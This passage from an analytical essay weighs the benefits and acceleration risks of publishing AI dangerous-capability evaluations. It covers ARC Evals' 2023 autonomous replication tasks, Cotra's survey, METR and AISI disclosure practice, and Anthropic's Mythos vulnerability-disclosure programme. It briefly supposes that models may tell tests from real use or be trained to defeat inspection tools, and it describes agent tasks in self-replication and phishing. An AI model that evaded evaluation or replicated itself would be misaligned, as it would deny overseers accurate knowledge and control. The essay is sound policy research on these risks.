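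The order is approximate, since a full transcript can contain the scaffold's prompts. Even the top row carries some risk, because a builder who learns that a method exists can spend a few dollars to have an AI system search for a better scaffold, and may soon find one.

### Christiano's case for sharing

In 2023 Christiano argued that evaluators should publish much more than they did, including test tasks, scores and detailed accounts of what agents do well and badly. He also accepted publishing small improvements in agent design when these were hard to separate from the results. His list did not include training methods.

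His main reason is that people take precautions against what they believe a system can do. When AI companies debate how well to guard a model against theft, much depends on how much harm a thief could do with it. Even a cautious company can fail if it misjudges what its system can do, for instance by assuming it can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond to dangerous abilities too, and clear public evidence makes a reckless policy harder to defend.

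Christiano expects less harm from faster progress, partly because outsiders learn more from this information than insiders do. Researchers who work with language models every day already have a good sense of the models' abilities, which legislators usually lack. The companies pushing hardest in 2023 were already limited by chips, money and trained staff, so a little more enthusiasm would not have sped them up much. He also doubts that early agent designs depended on any one inventor, since several people independently found step-by-step reasoning within two months of GPT-3's release.

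That history also gives his side reason for caution, because the method had little influence until academic papers described it. Publication can speed up the use of a method that somebody has already discovered.

Christiano guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. He also made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about abilities are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. If the benefit is a 20% cut in risk, that ratio makes the harm equivalent to a 2% to 4% increase. No measurement supports these numbers, and Christiano said the benefit is hard to quantify because nobody has a good way to measure an increase in understanding. His estimate of the harm also relied partly on the clawback, which is probably smaller now that companies invest heavily in agents.

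The ratio of benefit to harm depends heavily on whether people act on what they learn. If they take only a tenth of the useful precautions that Christiano had in mind, the benefit falls to between half and about the same as the harm. The estimate also covers only knowledge of what models can do, so it doesn't justify publishing a complete scaffold or a training method.

People can accept this argument without sharing Christiano's optimism about agents. Habryka expected agents to develop in one of the least safe ways possible, but still thought that sharing information about their abilities was good overall. One reader said the exchange had helped to separate the two kinds of disclosure, and thought it was bad to share techniques for training base models but fine to share tests, results and most elicitation methods.

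### When a test becomes a target

Developers can use a public test as a target and check their progress after every change. How much this matters depends on whether anyone has a reason to want a high score. In one online discussion, a contributor was not worried that AI researchers would train models to do well on tests of bioterrorism or cybercrime, but thought tests of automated AI research were much riskier. Another replied that a dishonest company might train for tests of dangerous abilities anyway, and expected honest companies to train for general biology and chemistry tasks, which have many legitimate uses.

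*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues) compares AI agents with human experts at AI research and development. Governments could use such results as a warning that AI may soon speed up its own development. But a company that wants agents to do its research can use the same test to improve them.

Cybersecurity has moved closer to this position since companies began selling AI tools for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Models also became much better at programming in general, so this rise does not show that anyone trained for the test.

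One of Christiano's readers worried that companies might compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities, to show that they had the most capable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview performed best on two new tests of how well models can build attacks, both developed with Anthropic's support. Such results could both alarm officials and attract buyers of security software.

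### Is there a plan for acting on the knowledge?

Nate Soares of MIRI doubted in 2023 that knowing more would help enough. "I don't think we have any workable plan", he wrote, for reacting when dangerous abilities arrive. He expected developers either to carry on, perhaps training models in ways that defeat the tools for inspecting them, or to realise how much trouble they were in and slow down drastically. He wanted people to put hard limits on AI abilities immediately and develop other approaches to AI. Tests could help to set and enforce such limits, but he didn't expect that to be their main use.

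Soares also thought that tests might miss the real problems and give a false sense of security. But he accepted that some visibility into what models can do is probably necessary, and his overall verdict on funding better measurements was "No idea".

Since then, companies and governments have written rules that tie some test results to safeguards. These rules are more of a plan than existed in 2023, at least for misuse of models that a company keeps on its own servers. They do less to answer Soares's objection about a takeover, because requiring a company to act when a model passes a threshold helps only if the company knows how to make such a model safe or is willing to stop.

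### The charge against evaluators

Alfour has accused groups such as METR of doing harm both by building unwarranted confidence when they miss an ability and by helping everyone amplify it when they find it, since they are then doing competitive elicitation work in public. Alfour accepts that research on hidden abilities has the same problem, because techniques that work on weaker models will probably also work on newer ones.

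The charge is strongest against an evaluator who publishes a complete method, but an evaluator can find an ability without publishing how to bring it out. One of Alfour's readers imagined discovering that even GPT-3 could explain how to make a new biological weapon if prompted strangely enough. The reader wrote that policymakers would need to know this, but that the prompt should stay secret.

Keeping the method secret has a drawback too, because outsiders can't check the result. They have to trust that the evaluators tried hard enough to draw out the ability before reporting a low score, and that they didn't exaggerate a high one. An independent team with confidential access can reduce this problem, but somebody still has to choose and pay the team.

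### One team can decide for everyone

A finding stays secret only if everyone who has it keeps quiet. Suppose ten teams discover the same dangerous prompt, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each team independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Philosophers call this problem, in which the most optimistic team in effect decides for the rest, the unilateralist's curse.

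Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues add in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that publishing by mistake is harder to correct than waiting by mistake, because a team can still publish later but can't take back information once it is out. This favours waiting when the team is very unsure, unless somebody urgently needs the warning.

One remedy is to ask the others first. In September 2023 Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was about to fund better measurements of what language models can do in the real world. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits were greater. Before going ahead, she asked 47 relatively senior people who worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI. Cotra's *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (2023) reports the 30 replies:

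| Overall view of the funding plan | Replies |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47, or 53%, would still have been in favour. The choice of people is a bigger weakness, because Cotra selected them herself. She also worked for an influential funder, and the survey was not anonymous. One critic said an independent party should have run it. Cotra was married to Christiano, which she disclosed, and she made the team he had helped to set up ineligible for the funding.

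The result supports better measurement and, less directly, sharing the findings. It doesn't support publishing better agents, because the funding excluded projects to build them. Habryka leaned positive, but said he would object if the money paid for something like a $5 million run to train leading models on a wide range of games. Eleven of the 30 said they felt torn at first.

### What would people have tried anyway?

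Another of Christiano's readers thought this should be the main question, and gave the example of ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT that a user set running in 2023 with the goal of destroying humanity. If people will try such a thing as soon as a model comes out, evaluators do little harm by trying it first in a controlled setting. Building a much better version that nobody else would have attempted is harder to justify.

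How soon others would have published a method puts a rough limit on the harm of publishing it now. If another team would have published the same scaffold in three weeks, publishing it today brings later work forward by three weeks at most. Publishing a training method that took a company a year to develop could give others a much longer head start. An evaluator therefore has better grounds for publishing a simple scaffold made of familiar parts than an unusual one, even if both produce the same score.

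Nobody can observe what would have happened without publication, so evaluators have to guess. They have a motive to guess that others were close behind, because this makes their decision look harmless. Among a few large companies, the guess can be self-fulfilling, since each may build a dangerous system because it expects the others to.

### Between secrecy and full publication

Most proposals hold back the parts of a finding that help builders most, or give defenders a head start. Each has a weakness.

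| Option | What builders don't get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish only the best score on each task across all models | A ranking of companies | Customers and regulators can't see which model needs safeguards |
| Release the tests but not the agents | A working scaffold | Developers can train for the tests |
| Publish scores but not the tests | A target to train for | Outsiders can't check the scores |
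| Tell developers or governments first | Everything, for a time | The developers may use it to speed up their own work |
| Wait until defences exist | The dangerous details, for a time | Some abilities have no obvious defence |

Whether an evaluator should release its tests but withhold the agents, or publish scores but withhold the tests, depends on whom it is worried about. Withholding the agents makes sense if the main danger is a small group that can run a scaffold but can't design one. Large companies can design their own scaffolds, so withholding the tests is more useful if they are the main concern.

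Telling governments and developers first gives them time to act without informing criminals. But a private warning creates no public pressure, and a company that receives one learns something useful for its own research. A contributor to a later debate compared secrecy about AI progress with the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. On this view, rivals will race as hard as they can and find out anyway, so secrecy mainly keeps the public and its representatives uninformed.

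A critic replied that publishing detailed internal results could show competitors which research to pursue and help them raise money. The disagreement is partly about which kind of information in the table would be published. A rival may already suspect that an ability exists, but would still learn a lot from the measurements a company uses to guide its training.

Drawing on practice in biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology, Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI companies have a board of safety and security staff review risky findings before publication. They also suggest storing findings in private repositories that record the date. Scientists often publish quickly to get credit for being first, and a dated record would let them prove they were first later, without releasing the details.

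Security researchers already delay publishing software flaws to allow time for a defence. They usually publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it or, if it is repaired sooner, about 45 days after the repair. The deadline gives the software's owner time to act and a reason not to put it off. The same approach can work for a hidden ability in a closed model, since the developer can add safeguards. For an open-weight model, a delay is useful only if it gives time for defences outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

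### ARC Evals in 2023

ARC Evals, the team that became METR, faced this choice with its first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, August 2023). The report examined whether an agent could survive and spread on its own by earning money, buying computing power, installing copies of itself and changing its approach when something failed. It tested three agents built on GPT-4 and one built on Anthropic's Claude on 12 tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a set of files to stealing a consenting student's university login with a fake email. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

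The team published the task specifications and the number of agents that completed each task. Reporting only a count made it harder to rank the models, as reporting only the best score would have. The team withheld the agents' code, the full transcripts and its more detailed notes on the agents' strengths and weaknesses.

ARC Evals wrote in *Managing risks of our own work* (2023) that its best guess was that fuller publication would reduce risk, and that most stakeholders would have approved. But some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns, so the team withheld some material out of caution. It planned to share part of this material with AI companies and policymakers, and invited safety researchers to ask for access. According to METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, the team also appointed a committee that could not overrule its decisions but could criticise them publicly.

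The kinds of information overlapped. The report described one attempt at the fake email step by step, including how the agent researched a different person with the same name. *ARC Evals new report* (2023) adds that the agent got stuck clicking on the wrong part of a web page. Such details show both how far the agents were from being dangerous and what a builder would need to fix.

#### A home-made copy

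Thomas Broadley, a programmer who later joined ARC Evals, soon tested how much protection the missing code gave. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* (2023) describes how he built his own GPT-4 agent with a command line and a web browser, ran it on his laptop, and spent two or three hours improving its prompt. The agent completed every task that ARC Evals' agents had completed and also created a Bitcoin wallet. It did worse on one task that an ARC Evals agent had partly completed, and Broadley did not try the three hardest tasks.

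His set-up differed from the original, and he could approve or edit the agent's commands, though he said he used this only to keep it within one directory. Even so, withholding the code did little to stop a competent programmer. ARC Evals had aimed only to match publicly available agents, so there may not have been much to protect. The result might have been different if it had built a far better agent.

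Broadley then faced the same decision. He hesitated to publish his code because he didn't want to advance agents by accident, though he noted that it used only what was already on the internet. One commenter advised releasing the test but no advanced agent, while another favoured publishing because the public evidence on agents was so poor. METR later included his agent in a public set of tools.

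#### What followed

The clearest evidence of acceleration predates the report. Toran Bruce Richards, who wrote AutoGPT, told ARC Evals that he was inspired by a description of its tests in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4. That description contained no scaffold to copy, which shows that even the least detailed kinds of disclosure can prompt someone to build an agent. ARC Evals thought a similar project would have appeared soon anyway, since LangChain's developers had started earlier and worked independently. AutoGPT also performed poorly, so it probably added little directly to what agents could do. Its popularity may have drawn other people into the field, but nobody has measured that.

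Tracing a precaution to the report is equally hard. Like the report, Anthropic's 2023 safety policy used a set of agent tasks with a pass mark. But ARC Evals was already working with Anthropic, so private advice could explain the resemblance just as well as publication.

### METR and AISI in 2026

METR is much more open about its agents now. In March 2024, METR's founder, Barnes, and a colleague announced a public set of resources for testing autonomous agents. By 2026 METR was publishing results for named models and explaining how its Triframe scaffold works. These disclosures probably don't help agent builders much, because commercial scaffolds perform about as well as Triframe.

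Commercial secrecy may now limit what the public learns more than evaluators' caution does. For example, readers cannot check the most important reasoning in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace because of Anthropic's redactions.

AISI publishes many scores but sometimes hides which model produced them. Its report on monitoring used the code name DERWENT for one new model. The code name lets other researchers see that a problem exists without setting off a comparison between companies, but it doesn't help a customer deciding whether to trust a particular product. A former employee said that AISI's teams test models periodically, including unreleased ones, and publish without much of a pattern. If so, outsiders can infer very little from the absence of a published result.

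AISI's finding that agents achieve more with larger token budgets is also a method anyone can use. But the idea is obvious and a typical run is cheap, so others would almost certainly have tried it. Testers probably learned more than attackers, because the results showed that testers' usual token limits were hiding abilities. That makes this one of the better cases for publishing a method along with the score. Still, AISI's figures don't measure how many testers or attackers raised their limits as a result.

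### Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a much larger test of partial disclosure. The company announced what the model could do but did not release it to the public because, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software first.

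Anthropic treated different kinds of information differently. It published scores and test findings immediately, in a 244-page document. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, *The Batch*, noted in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) that Anthropic had never before published such a document for a model it wasn't selling. Anthropic planned to use the findings to prepare safeguards for later models.

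Anthropic described individual flaws in detail only after the software's owners had fixed them. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that it hasn't changed. This puts into practice the dated private record that Wasil and colleagues proposed.

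Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the risks were credible and called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), instead called the project a fantastic public relations move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details needed to judge its claims. Delaying the details of dangerous flaws is defensible, but it means Anthropic is asking for trust on a matter in which it has a commercial interest.

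#### Flaws reported and flaws repaired

Anthropic said that by 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and that they had repaired 75. It said that the usual 90 days had barely begun and that some repairs happen without an announcement. It also admitted that the project was adding to the load on maintainers who already had too much to do. Some of them asked Anthropic to slow down.

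Later figures were worse. Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published by VulnCheck, a security company that tracks vulnerabilities, compares two versions of Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software.

| In Anthropic's public record | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the models reported finding | 26,153 | 37,966 |
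| Findings made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | Over 1,650 |

The fixes come to 0.6% of all findings in November, but that figure makes the repair work look slower than it is, because people have to check most findings before maintainers are told about them. Anthropic said in October that it had found over 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. The fixes come to about 3% of the findings made public, which is still low.

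The public record also leaves out much of the work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German reply to VulnCheck, points out that the record doesn't include flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than all the fixes in the public record. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of recorded fixes.

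Some of the findings may not have been worth reporting. Security specialists checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated serious and found that 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were much less satisfied with reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. According to VulnCheck, they decided that 19 of 34 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were real but minor, and had not yet assessed the other 9. This is only one project, and the service leaves more of the checking to maintainers, but it shows that a warning can take up a lot of its recipients' time.

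Repairs went faster when organisations fixed their own code. In three weeks, business customers used Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.7 to repair over 2,100 flaws. Restricting the best model gave defenders a head start, but they also needed staff to use it. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and repairing them and getting the repairs installed.

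#### Did the delay help?

The disclosure clearly led to precautions. Partners searched their software with a model they would not otherwise have had, and some released many more fixes than usual. Anthropic says the project also prompted other organisations to check their code with public models. It is harder to know how many attacks this prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 vulnerabilities, and Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that the fixes came in time, or that attackers had not yet worked out how to use the flaws.

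The head start lasted about five months. The online mythos.one guide *How to Use Claude Mythos* reports that the public has had access since 1 September to Claude Fable 5.1, the same model as the restricted Mythos 5.1 but with stricter safeguards. A week later, Anthropic's record listed only 202 open-source flaws as fixed. The public version refuses risky cybersecurity requests or passes them to less capable models, so the release's safety depended heavily on safeguards as well as on fixing flaws.

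Anthropic's announcement also revealed to rivals and attackers that a model could do this. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed one of AISI's simulated attacks as often as Mythos Preview had in April. A company can't develop a leading model from nothing in a month, so OpenAI must have been close already. This fits Christiano's view that most advances would happen anyway. The announcement could still have encouraged investment in models that find flaws, or persuaded criminals to try the models they already had. We can't tell from the counts of flaws and fixes whether it did, because they would look much the same either way.
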